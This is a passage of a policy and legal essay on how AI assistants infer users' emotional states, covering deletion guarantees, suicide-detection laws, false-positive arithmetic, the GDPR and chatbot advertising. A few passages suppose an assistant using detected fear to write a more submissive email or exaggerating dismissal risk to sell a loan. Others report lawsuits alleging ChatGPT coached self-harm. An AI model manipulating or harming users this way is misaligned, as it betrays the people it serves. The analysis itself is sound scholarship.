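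The researchers also tested defences. Those that altered individual responses still leaked a good deal. Stronger controls that took account of earlier requests leaked less but made the assistant worse at personalised tasks. Some of this trade-off seems unavoidable, because an assistant that never acted on a preference would reveal nothing but would also be useless as a personal assistant.

The study is weaker evidence about mental states. The histories in its commercial test were synthetic, and its examples are a vegetarian diet and an interest in travel photography. A diet constrains many choices in the same direction, whereas a fear of dismissal might affect only a few. But those few could be the ones an employer wants to know about. If the employee's assistant negotiates shifts with the manager's scheduling software and accepts every unpaid extra hour, the manager could learn, without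 seeing the profile, that the employee is afraid to refuse.

The same approach could help users. Someone who has deleted a memory could make a series of ordinary requests and check whether the assistant's answers still reflect it. Answers that do would be a reason to complain, although their absence would not prove that the company had deleted anything.

### Whether instant deletion avoids the law

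A company might argue that the law does not apply to an inference that exists for only a fraction of a second. Courts have considered a similar argument about police cameras that check every passing person or vehicle against a wanted list and immediately discard the data on those that do not match.

In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that a camera which read a car's number plate, found no match and deleted the data at once did not interfere with the driver's rights. The court changed its position in December 2018, in a case about Bavaria's police. It held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver whose plate the camera reads, because the police check all of them deliberately and can find the wanted cars only by scanning the others. The court kept an exception for data that a system captures unintentionally, for purely technical reasons, and discards without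 a trace, if the authorities have no interest in it.

English courts reached a compatible result in *Bridges*, about facial recognition in Cardiff. South Wales Police almost immediately deleted the facial measurements of people who did not match its watchlist. This reduced the interference with their right to private life, but the High Court held in 2019 that scanning them still interfered with that right, though it found the interference justified. The Court of Appeal ruled against the police in 2020, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to place the cameras.

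Both cases concern the state's duties towards citizens, so they don't bind a chatbot company directly. The GDPR is more relevant to companies in Europe, and it covers any operation on personal data, however brief. The camera cases still help distinguish two kinds of momentary conclusion.

A classifier that scans every message for suicide risk and discards the low scores works much like the number-plate cameras. The company checks everyone on purpose, and the sleepless employee is one of the non-matches. A pattern of activations that tracks fear while a model drafts an email is closer to the German court's exception, provided that nobody wanted it and nothing depends on it. That comparison is weaker if the developer trained the assistant to notice and respond to distress, because the developer then has an interest in the inference even if it lasts only a moment.

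Horiuchi's proposed staged duties would have a similar effect. The first would begin before a company had drawn any conclusion, and keeping or sharing a conclusion would renew the later ones. A company that deleted its conclusion immediately would avoid the renewed duties but would still have to justify having sought it.

That seems the right way to treat short-lived inferences. Deletion should make processing easier to justify because it prevents later misuse. But if deletion exempted processing from the law altogether, the insurer could use its chatbot to exploit a desperate customer every night without having to explain itself to anyone.

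### Four kinds of guarantee

Promises to delete an inference differ in what a user has to trust, and the weakest kind relies on the company's policy. OpenAI's 30-day deletion promise contained an exception for legal requirements, so the preservation order did not breach it. Such exceptions are likely to matter more in future. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, advises businesses to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. That is sensible advice for a company that may face a lawsuit, but it means that well-prepared companies will have deletion systems that can be switched off.

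A contract is somewhat better, because the customer can sue if the company breaks it. But the Times case shows that a contract to delete data gives much less protection than a contract not to store it. Wang acknowledged that OpenAI might have contractual obligations to its users and still refused to change the order. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements because there was nothing to preserve. Even they have to trust that OpenAI logs nothing, and the agreement protects the business that signed it more than the people who use its product. If the employee's message passes through such a business, the business can still keep its own copy.

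Inspectable hardware replaces some of this trust with evidence. One example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. When a server starts, its chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. The user's device compares the fingerprint with a public log of approved software, which outside researchers can examine. The device then encrypts the request so that only a server with matching software can read it. Apple designed that software to keep nothing after answering.

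Unlike a privacy policy, this can give outsiders good reason to believe that a server deletes what it processes. It does not prove that the software has no flaws or that nobody has tampered with the machine. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers by attaching equipment to their memory. The assurance also ends when the reply leaves the server, so an app that saves the reply also keeps any conclusion in it.

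In November 2025, OpenAI described a different plan, to encrypt messages on the user's device so that not even the company could read them. This would protect stored chats from a demand like the Times's. But a message has to be decrypted before a model can answer it, and the user needs a separate guarantee about what happens to it at that point. OpenAI also planned to use automated systems to detect safety problems and to send the most serious cases to human reviewers. Those systems would still draw conclusions about users, some of which would leave the encrypted chat.

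Running the model on the employee's device protects best against a court order like Wang's, because the developer has no text to preserve. This is the best option only if outsiders can also inspect the app. A closed app could analyse the message locally and send the developer only the label "afraid of dismissal", and someone monitoring the connection would see just a few encrypted bytes. The device may also store chats and memories, which matters a great deal if it is a work laptop that the manager's IT department controls.

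None of the four restricts how an assistant uses a conclusion it still has. A model on the employee's own phone could detect the fear, write a more submissive email than the employee would have chosen, and delete everything before the employee pressed send.

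## Laws that require chatbots to detect suicide risk

New York, California and China now require companies that run certain chatbots to notice when a user may be thinking about suicide, whether or not the user has consented. Under the GDPR, a company usually needs a user's explicit consent to record that they may be ill. A company that offers the same chatbot in Albany and Berlin may therefore need explicit consent in Berlin to draw a conclusion that it has to draw in Albany.

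### What the statutes require

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires anyone who operates an AI companion to have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation". If the chatbot detects such thoughts in what a user writes, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

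The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, the National Law Review reported. It requires operators to have a protocol to stop their chatbot from producing content about suicide. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The law doesn't directly require operators to detect suicide risk, but they can't make that referral without noticing what the user expressed.

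China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services require users to give the provider an emergency contact or a guardian's details, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The provider has to contact that person promptly if the user's life is in danger.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
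| What the provider has to notice | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicide and self-harm, extreme emotions, major financial loss, signs of dependence |
| What it has to do | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Calm the user, encourage them to seek help, intervene in emergencies and tell the contact |
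| What it has to report | Nothing | Its protocols and yearly number of referrals, from July 2027 | A safety assessment, including how it identifies users in extreme states |
| What it has to keep | No specific rule | No specific rule | Network logs, as other laws require |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

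The two American laws refer to what a user expresses. "I want to kill myself" needs no inference, but "They'll manage without me after Friday" could be about suicide or a new job. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York does not define an "expression" of self-harm or, beyond the referral, what counts as reasonable. A cautious company will therefore look for hints too, which means inferring a mental state the user has not stated.

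California also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on what these are. An earlier draft would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo independent audits, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The final law requires them to report the number of referrals instead, and it does not require audits. This number cannot show whether the referrals reached the right people, because a high number could mean either that many users were suicidal or that the detector was oversensitive. The reports must not contain personal information.

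In China, companies must tell a relative or friend when a user clearly shows that they are in extreme danger, in the wording of City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The December 2025 draft also required companies to bring in a human operator, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final article does not mention a human operator, so software could apparently alert the relative or friend before any person had read the conversation. The article also does not specify how much of the conversation the company may reveal to them.

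The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide which users are vulnerable, and propose also considering users' mental condition. A company could hardly do this without assessing every user.

The sleepless employee's message would probably trigger none of these duties, because it contains no hint of suicide. The laws might not cover the product either. New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency. China excludes work assistants that do not offer continuing emotional interaction. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as productivity or customer service, so it is unclear how the law applies to a general assistant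 that people use both to draft emails and to talk to when they are lonely.

### New York's second law

New York's governor signed another law on chatbots and children on 28 October 2026, as ABC News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the duty to detect suicidal thoughts in place, but two of its prohibitions make that duty harder to carry out for users under 18.

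The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) prohibits chatbots from asking minors unprompted questions about their emotions that go beyond a direct response. It also prohibits them from using information about a minor's health or well-being acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The law covers most general assistants because it applies, with narrow exceptions, to any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

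Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that they want to die, then on Wednesday, in a new session, asks for help with farewell letters to their friends. Someone changing schools could make the same request, so it is alarming only because of Monday's message. OpenAI creates safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier warning signs, for cases like this. The new law would apparently bar chatbots from using such notes with minors in New York.

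A company could argue that "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts include remembering what a child said in an earlier session, and that the new law expressly preserves the old one. The state could reply that checking each session separately is also a reasonable effort. The twelve-hour limit serves a sensible purpose by stopping a product from using a child's confidences to deepen the child's attachment to it. An exception for suicide prevention would have preserved that purpose. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law and may still be able to clarify whether the limit applies to detecting suicide risk. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

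### More statutes and eight lawsuits

Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists 16 chatbot laws that 15 states had enacted by August 2026. Maine's law only requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, while Oregon's requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a referral, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Some bills in Gluck and Fryc's tracker provide for emergency reports to the police. A later edition of the Future of Privacy Forum tracker lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

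Companies also face pressure from laws that do not mention chatbots. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

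The states suing OpenAI are relying on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Idaho and Nebraska have also passed chatbot laws, which do not apply until July 2027. A company that did no screening because no statute yet required it could therefore still be sued over what its chatbot told a suicidal user.

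### How ChatGPT escalates a conversation

In ChatGPT, detection begins with the model that writes the reply. OpenAI and its clinical advisers wrote detailed guides to the signs of different kinds of distress and used them to train the model to respond, for instance by suggesting a helpline. OpenAI also moves sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. The user may then receive a different kind of answer without being told in the conversation what conclusion prompted it.

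Separate automated systems pass the most serious cases to trained reviewers, and an adult's trusted contact may then receive a notice. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would alert parents by email, text message and phone notification if their accounts were linked to their teenager's, unless they had opted out.

OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the police. In August 2025, it said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

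In this system, the model's reading of a message may affect only one reply, whereas the reviewers' judgment can lead to a parent being notified. Notifying a parent therefore requires more confidence than changing a reply.

### A million users and 11,335 flags

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one group. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the first two totals.

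OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. When an event is this rare, a small change in how a company measures it can greatly change the total.

Rarity also causes trouble for any detector. Let $p$ be the share of users who are at risk. Let $s$ be the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of those users that it flags, and $c$ its specificity, which is the share of all other users that it correctly leaves alone. The share of flags that are correct is

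$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

If 0.15 percent of users are at risk, matching OpenAI's figure, then a million users include 1,500 at risk. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99 percent, it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12 percent of the 11,335 people it flags are at risk.

These accuracies are invented for the illustration, and the result depends heavily on the specificity.

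| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

OpenAI's system may well do better than the detector in the first row, which would flag 1.1 percent of users, more than seven times the 0.15 percent that OpenAI reported. If OpenAI's figure is a raw count of flagged users, its system cannot have wrongly flagged more than 0.15 percent of users in a week. If OpenAI corrected the figure for false alarms, little can be inferred from it about specificity. Either way, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of dangerous conversations, and it compares the task to testing for a rare disease.

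The calculation also overstates the detector's performance, because it assumes that everyone who writes about suicidal plans is at risk. Only a small minority of people who think about suicide attempt it, so even a correct flag is weak evidence that someone will act. A detector that reads messages also cannot identify people who never mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot.

### What a flag can justify

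With 99 percent specificity, the detector flags about 7.4 people who are not at risk for every at-risk person it flags. Responding to every flag is worthwhile only if the response helps the at-risk person more than it harms the other 7.4 combined.

A helpline message passes this test easily. Most of the 9,985 people flagged by mistake would lose a few seconds and perhaps feel some irritation. Anthropic follows the same reasoning with its helpline banner. The duties to respond in New York, California and China all include at least this kind of help, and all three are reasonable even without an accurate detector.

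Human review is more intrusive than a helpline message because a stranger reads a private conversation, and nearly nine in ten of the flags would be false alarms. At 800 million weekly users, the detector in the example would produce about 9 million flags a week. At three minutes per flag, the company would need more than 11,000 full-time reviewers. In practice, it would have to set a stricter threshold for review than for the helpline message, and so would miss more of the people in danger.

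But review can greatly reduce the number of errors. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 percent of the correct flags and reject 95 percent of the false ones. Of the 11,335 flagged people, 1,215 who are at risk and about 499 who are not would still be flagged, so about 71 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. This optimistically assumes that reviewers do not make the same mistakes as the software, though both read the same words. Even experts disagree about such conversations. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable.

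Telling a parent or friend is more serious because the disclosure cannot be undone. A teenager's parents may be the reason for the distress, and an employee may have named a colleague as an emergency contact years earlier. OpenAI's arrangement for adults is easier to defend than China's because naming a trusted contact is optional, while users in China can choose whom to name but must name someone. The requirement that the danger be clear limits mistaken calls, but a 12 percent detector with no human check would be a very poor way to meet it.

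A call to the police needs far better evidence than any of these. Officers may force their way in or take the person to hospital against their will, and some welfare checks have ended with the police injuring or killing the person they came to help. Even after the human review in the example, three visits in ten would go to someone who was not at risk. A company should never call the police on the basis of a score alone, but it could justify a call if the user described a specific and imminent act, a trained person had read the conversation, and nothing gentler would work in time.

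### Screening everyone to find a few

The company has to screen a million people to find 1,350. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue in *Affective AI Safety* (2026) that detecting emotions can violate privacy and that, over time, people may "self-police" what they feel or show. The employee might leave out the third night without sleep if they knew software was scoring each message for signs of a crisis.

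Self-censorship also makes screening less effective. If one in five of the 1,500 people at risk stopped confiding in the chatbot because they feared a call to their parents or the police, the detector would find 1,080 people instead of 1,350. The other 270 would not get the helpline message. Calling parents or the police over a few conversations can therefore reduce the number of people the helpline message protects. This is a good reason for companies to tell users exactly what can trigger a notice to somebody else.

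The case for screening is that a person in danger is worse off if the chatbot ignores them. Ifländer and colleagues themselves cite research finding that chatbots often respond badly in a crisis and sometimes make self-harm easier. In *Carrier v. OpenAI*, a mother who lost her child alleges that ChatGPT put engagement ahead of responding to suicide threats. She wants the court to order OpenAI to provide safeguards by default, according to Tech Justice Law's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI*. Safeguards that users have to switch on would miss many people who never expected to need them.

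Some privacy advocates support such pressure on companies. The website Reclaim the Net questioned the privacy cost of a New Jersey bill on chatbot liability, but also reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supported the bill. EPIC's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* repeats the center's reason, which is that major chatbot companies have shown they "will not voluntarily prioritize user safety over profits".

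The case for screening is strongest when the result is used only within the conversation. An assistant has to read the whole message to answer it, so noticing a threat of suicide exposes no additional text to anyone, and a reply that ignored the threat would be callous. This argument does not justify storing a risk score, adding it to a profile or using it for anything else, and a person who needed a helpline does not benefit from a label kept for months afterward.

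### A legal basis in the EU

Facebook faced this conflict before chatbot companies did. In November 2017 it announced that it would use AI to detect posts by suicidal users in most of the world, but not in the European Union.

A company that creates a suicide-risk score for a European user needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Because the score is probably health data, the company also needs an exception under Article 9. Article 6 allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. A New York or California law that requires detection of suicidal thoughts therefore provides no basis for screening people in Berlin. Legitimate interest is a more promising basis, because preventing a death is a stronger interest than Budapest Bank's interest in avoiding complaints.

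Article 9 is harder to satisfy, because legitimate interest is not among its exceptions. It allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This could cover a user who loses consciousness mid-conversation, but it cannot cover routine screening of users who are able to consent. The exception for health care requires a professional bound by secrecy, which a general chatbot does not have.

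That leaves explicit consent or new legislation. Consent has to be free, so a company that refused to serve anyone who declined screening would struggle to show that its users' consent was valid. If it let people decline, those most afraid of the consequences might be the most likely to do so, and some of them would be at risk. Article 9 also allows the EU or a member state to pass a law permitting processing for reasons of substantial public interest, if the law is proportionate and includes specific safeguards. Such a law could require a helpline message in the conversation and human review before anyone else learned of the risk, and could ban companies from using the score for any other purpose.

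A company that has neither consent nor such a law to rely on could limit itself to what the user has said. If the employee wrote "I want to die" under the draft email, any regulator would find it hard to condemn a reply with a helpline number, even if the words are health data. The legal risk is much greater if a separate system gives a risk score to everyone who writes that they cannot sleep.

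## Advertising based on chatbot conversations

The signs of distress that lead a chatbot to show a helpline number would also interest an advertiser. Someone who hasn't slept for three nights and is afraid of losing their job might buy sleeping pills, interview coaching or a loan. Meta and OpenAI both use conversations with their assistants to choose advertisements. Both companies set their own limits on this practice, and EU law adds others.

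### What Meta and OpenAI use

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees advertisements for hiking boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics to show advertisements, but it has not made the same promise about the posts and videos it recommends.

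The revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. If a colleague asked Meta AI how to help the sleepless employee, Facebook could learn about the employee's troubles from that conversation.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and brought them to 31 European countries in August. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements are labelled and appear below the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the system uses the "context and intent" of the current conversation. Advertisers can also supply hints describing the conversations, topics or keywords for which their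 product might be relevant, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT the basics*.

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that can shape advertisements | Typed and spoken chats with Meta AI | The current chat, plus past chats and memories if the user's settings allow it |
| Main exclusions | Health, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, union membership | Chats about personal health, politics, serious distress or hardship; temporary chats |
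| Where the practice does not apply | Some regions | Plans more expensive than Go; users identified as under 18 |
| What users can switch off | Some kinds of advertisement, through ad preferences | Personalisation, the use of past chats and memories, or all advertisements in return for lower usage limits |

Meta wrote that the change would apply in "most regions" but did not name the exceptions, which news reports at the time listed as the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. In its announcement, Meta did not mention a setting that keeps all AI chats out of advertising, although WhatsApp chats do not affect a person's other Meta accounts unless the person has linked the accounts.

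OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Users there could still see advertisements matched to their current chat, as can anyone who turns personalisation off. Turning it off would therefore not prevent an advertisement from appearing below the employee's draft email.

OpenAI gives advertisers totals such as views and clicks, not users' conversations. But if a lender aimed an advertisement at conversations about running out of money and linked it to a web page used only for that advertisement, the lender would still have a rough idea of what each visitor had been discussing.

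### Topics, intentions and weaknesses

An advertisement can match the topic of a conversation or what a system has concluded about the user's mood or weakness. If an employee's message to a chatbot is about writing to a manager, an advertisement for a grammar checker would match the topic. A system would have to infer something like "worried about money and may act quickly" to choose an advertisement for a payday loan, which is a small, expensive loan due on the borrower's next payday.

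The published terms of both companies permit matching ads to the topic of a conversation. OpenAI's terms also permit matching ads to the user's intention, which is often harmless. For example, a user who asks which running shoes suit wide feet probably wants to buy some.

OpenAI restricts the use of users' weaknesses in advertising more than Meta does. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, prohibits advertisements in conversations that show significant mental distress, loneliness, serious financial hardship or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI has to detect distress to follow this policy, so a ban on inferring distress would also remove the protection.

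However, the policy might not protect the employee. Under the policy, "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible", and the employee mentions the lost sleep only in passing. The policy also concerns the conversation in which an advertisement appears, and neither it nor the help page expressly stops OpenAI from using a distressed conversation to choose an advertisement for a later, harmless conversation. If personalisation was on and ChatGPT had stored "afraid of losing their job" on Monday, that memory could affect which advertisement the employee saw below a recipe on Thursday.

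A payday-loan advertisement would also face OpenAI's restrictions on financial advertising. OpenAI may approve advertisements for personal loans in the United States case by case, but its policy does not mention payday loans. Outside the United States, it prohibits advertisements for financial services unless it has approved them. A sleep supplement might be easier to advertise, since the policy may allow supplements that major retailers sell widely, as long as the advertisement makes no medical claims.

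These limits can change quickly. In April 2026, a month after first publishing the policy, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking advertisements in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. It continued to exclude advertisements from sensitive conversations.

Meta's list of excluded topics resembles the GDPR's list of special-category data, so it should cover a conversation about depression, but it doesn't mention fear, loneliness or debt. Meta's announcement describes learning people's interests and doesn't mention their moods, but the listed exclusions wouldn't stop Meta from using an inference such as "afraid of dismissal".

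Suspicion about this kind of advertising has a precedent. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for an advertiser, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state and that the analysis was meant to show how people expressed themselves. The incident showed that a company can study its users' moods even if its advertising tools don't target them, though it did not establish that anyone had bought such advertising.

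### How users judged conclusions about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues asked their 18 participants how comfortable they would be with advertisers using such inferences. The researchers' software, the Reflective Layer, showed the messages behind each inference and estimated how sensitive it was. Participants explored the results for about 15 minutes, then each rated about 12 inferences. They chose half themselves, and the software added the most sensitive remaining inference from each of six categories.

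On a five-point scale, participants' average rating was 4.33 for "interested" and 1.67 for "upset". One participant compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when these also surprised them. Intrusive inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74 when they were surprising and 3.17 when they were not. One participant, whom the tool had described as possibly socially isolated, did not say this was wrong, but she had not expected a system to infer it from her conversations.

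Some inferences misrepresented participants because they came from text about something else. When one participant pasted a job advertisement into ChatGPT, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Accurate inferences could also be unwelcome if they did not fit a participant's reason for using ChatGPT. One participant who used it mainly for work saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters. Participants considered 166 inferences accurate but rated 23 of them as not useful for the system to know.

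The researchers interpret these reactions using contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. On this view, the chatbot may use the employee's remark about sleep to write the email, because the employee made it for that purpose, but an advertiser would need a separate justification to use it.

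The comfort ratings support this interpretation.

| Kind of inference | Used by the AI platform to improve conversations | Used by advertisers | Used by outside tools that act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| All six categories | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |

Participants were less comfortable with advertisers using their interests than with the AI platform using inferences about their relationships. They rated even interest-based advertisements, such as one for hiking boots, slightly below the middle of the comfort scale. In interviews, some feared that advertisers would exploit vulnerabilities such as health conditions or trouble managing time, and one called this "dystopian".

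These results cannot show how common such views are. All 18 participants lived in the United States, 15 of them used language models daily, and the group was relatively young and familiar with AI. People who avoid chatbots because they distrust them could not take part. The tool's inferences may also differ from those ChatGPT would draw.

The survey asked only about sharing a profile with the AI platform for better conversations or with advertisers for targeting, so the ratings don't show whether participants objected to the recipient or to the purpose. OpenAI's arrangement falls between these cases because OpenAI selects the advertisement itself and does not pass the conversation on. Participants might have accepted this more readily than giving their profile to an advertiser, or they might have objected just as strongly to the purpose.

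### A payday-loan advertisement under EU law

Suppose an assistant in the EU drafts the employee's email and then shows a truthful, labelled advertisement for a payday loan. The assistant's advertising system chose the advertisement because it inferred that the employee was afraid of losing their income. Two bans in the AI Act might apply, both in force since 2 February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is intended to materially distort a person's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

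The loan advertisement would probably pass this test. Under the recitals, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons a person can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that process. The employee can inspect an accurate interest rate, but cannot see why the advertisement appeared that night. A regulator would have a stronger case if the assistant had also exaggerated the danger of dismissal in its reply to make the loan look necessary.

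Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act seems more relevant because it prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or reasonably likely significant harm. A long-term mental illness might count as a disability, but a few nights of exhaustion or fear would not.

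The employee's finances might count as an economic situation. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, temporary unemployment or heavy debt can qualify, but loneliness, which anyone may experience, does not. One example in the guidelines is a system that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in desperate financial difficulty. The employee, however, still has a job and has not mentioned money. If the message had read "I've been out of work since March and can't pay the rent", the same advertisement would be much more likely to breach the ban.

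Significant harm is a separate requirement. A single loan with a small fee might not cause it, but a series of loans, each repaying the last, could. Under the recitals, harm that accumulates over time can count, but an investigator looking at one advertisement would see only the first loan.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, has a simpler rule that requires no proof of harm. Article 26(3) prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. Unlike the GDPR's restrictions on such data, it makes no exception for explicit consent.

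This rule would not stop the loan advertisement if the system relied only on the inference "afraid of losing an income", which is probably not special-category data. It could stop an advertisement for sleeping pills based on the inference that the same employee "has insomnia", because that is a claim about health.

The rule might not apply to chatbots. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Facebook and Instagram do this, but private conversations with ChatGPT are not published. Just before OpenAI launched ads in Europe, Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how regulators would approach chatbot ads.

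If the rule did apply, OpenAI could not avoid it just by calling an advertisement unpersonalised. Matching an advertisement to a chatbot conversation, unlike matching one to a news article, can involve analysing what the user has just written about themselves. A system that uses this message to evaluate the user's health or finances is profiling the user, even if it doesn't use earlier chats.

The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices, from 2005, fits the employee's situation better. A court judging whether a seller put undue pressure on a consumer considers whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". Loss of sleep and fear of dismissal could qualify, and the directive does not require significant harm. But keeping the chat private from advertisers makes it harder to hold the lender responsible, because the lender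 has not seen the conversation and can say it knew nothing about the employee's condition. A regulator would have to argue that the company running the advertising system knew enough and applied the pressure itself.

The GDPR's rules on legal basis and direct marketing would still apply, whereas UNESCO's recommendations on targeted advertising are not binding.

### How strong hidden influence is

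These gaps matter less if hidden influence hardly works. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence for that view. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each group a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

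Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's views vary), or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on them in ordinary life.

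This is reassuring about politics and counts against the idea that a chatbot can slowly reprogram its users without their noticing, but it is much weaker evidence about the payday loan. The experiment measured an opinion, which people can hold for years and defend with familiar arguments. The employee would be making one decision on one night, perhaps to do something they were already considering. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of persuasive chatbots, cautions that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable.

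The experiment's result is also an average over everyone in a group. A company that targeted distressed people would choose them because they were unusually easy to influence at that moment, and an average over 3,160 people is weak evidence of how they would respond. Even a small effect could be worthwhile to a lender. If an advertisement led one in a hundred viewers to take a loan they would otherwise have refused, a million viewers would take 10,000 such loans, and each borrower would owe the full amount.

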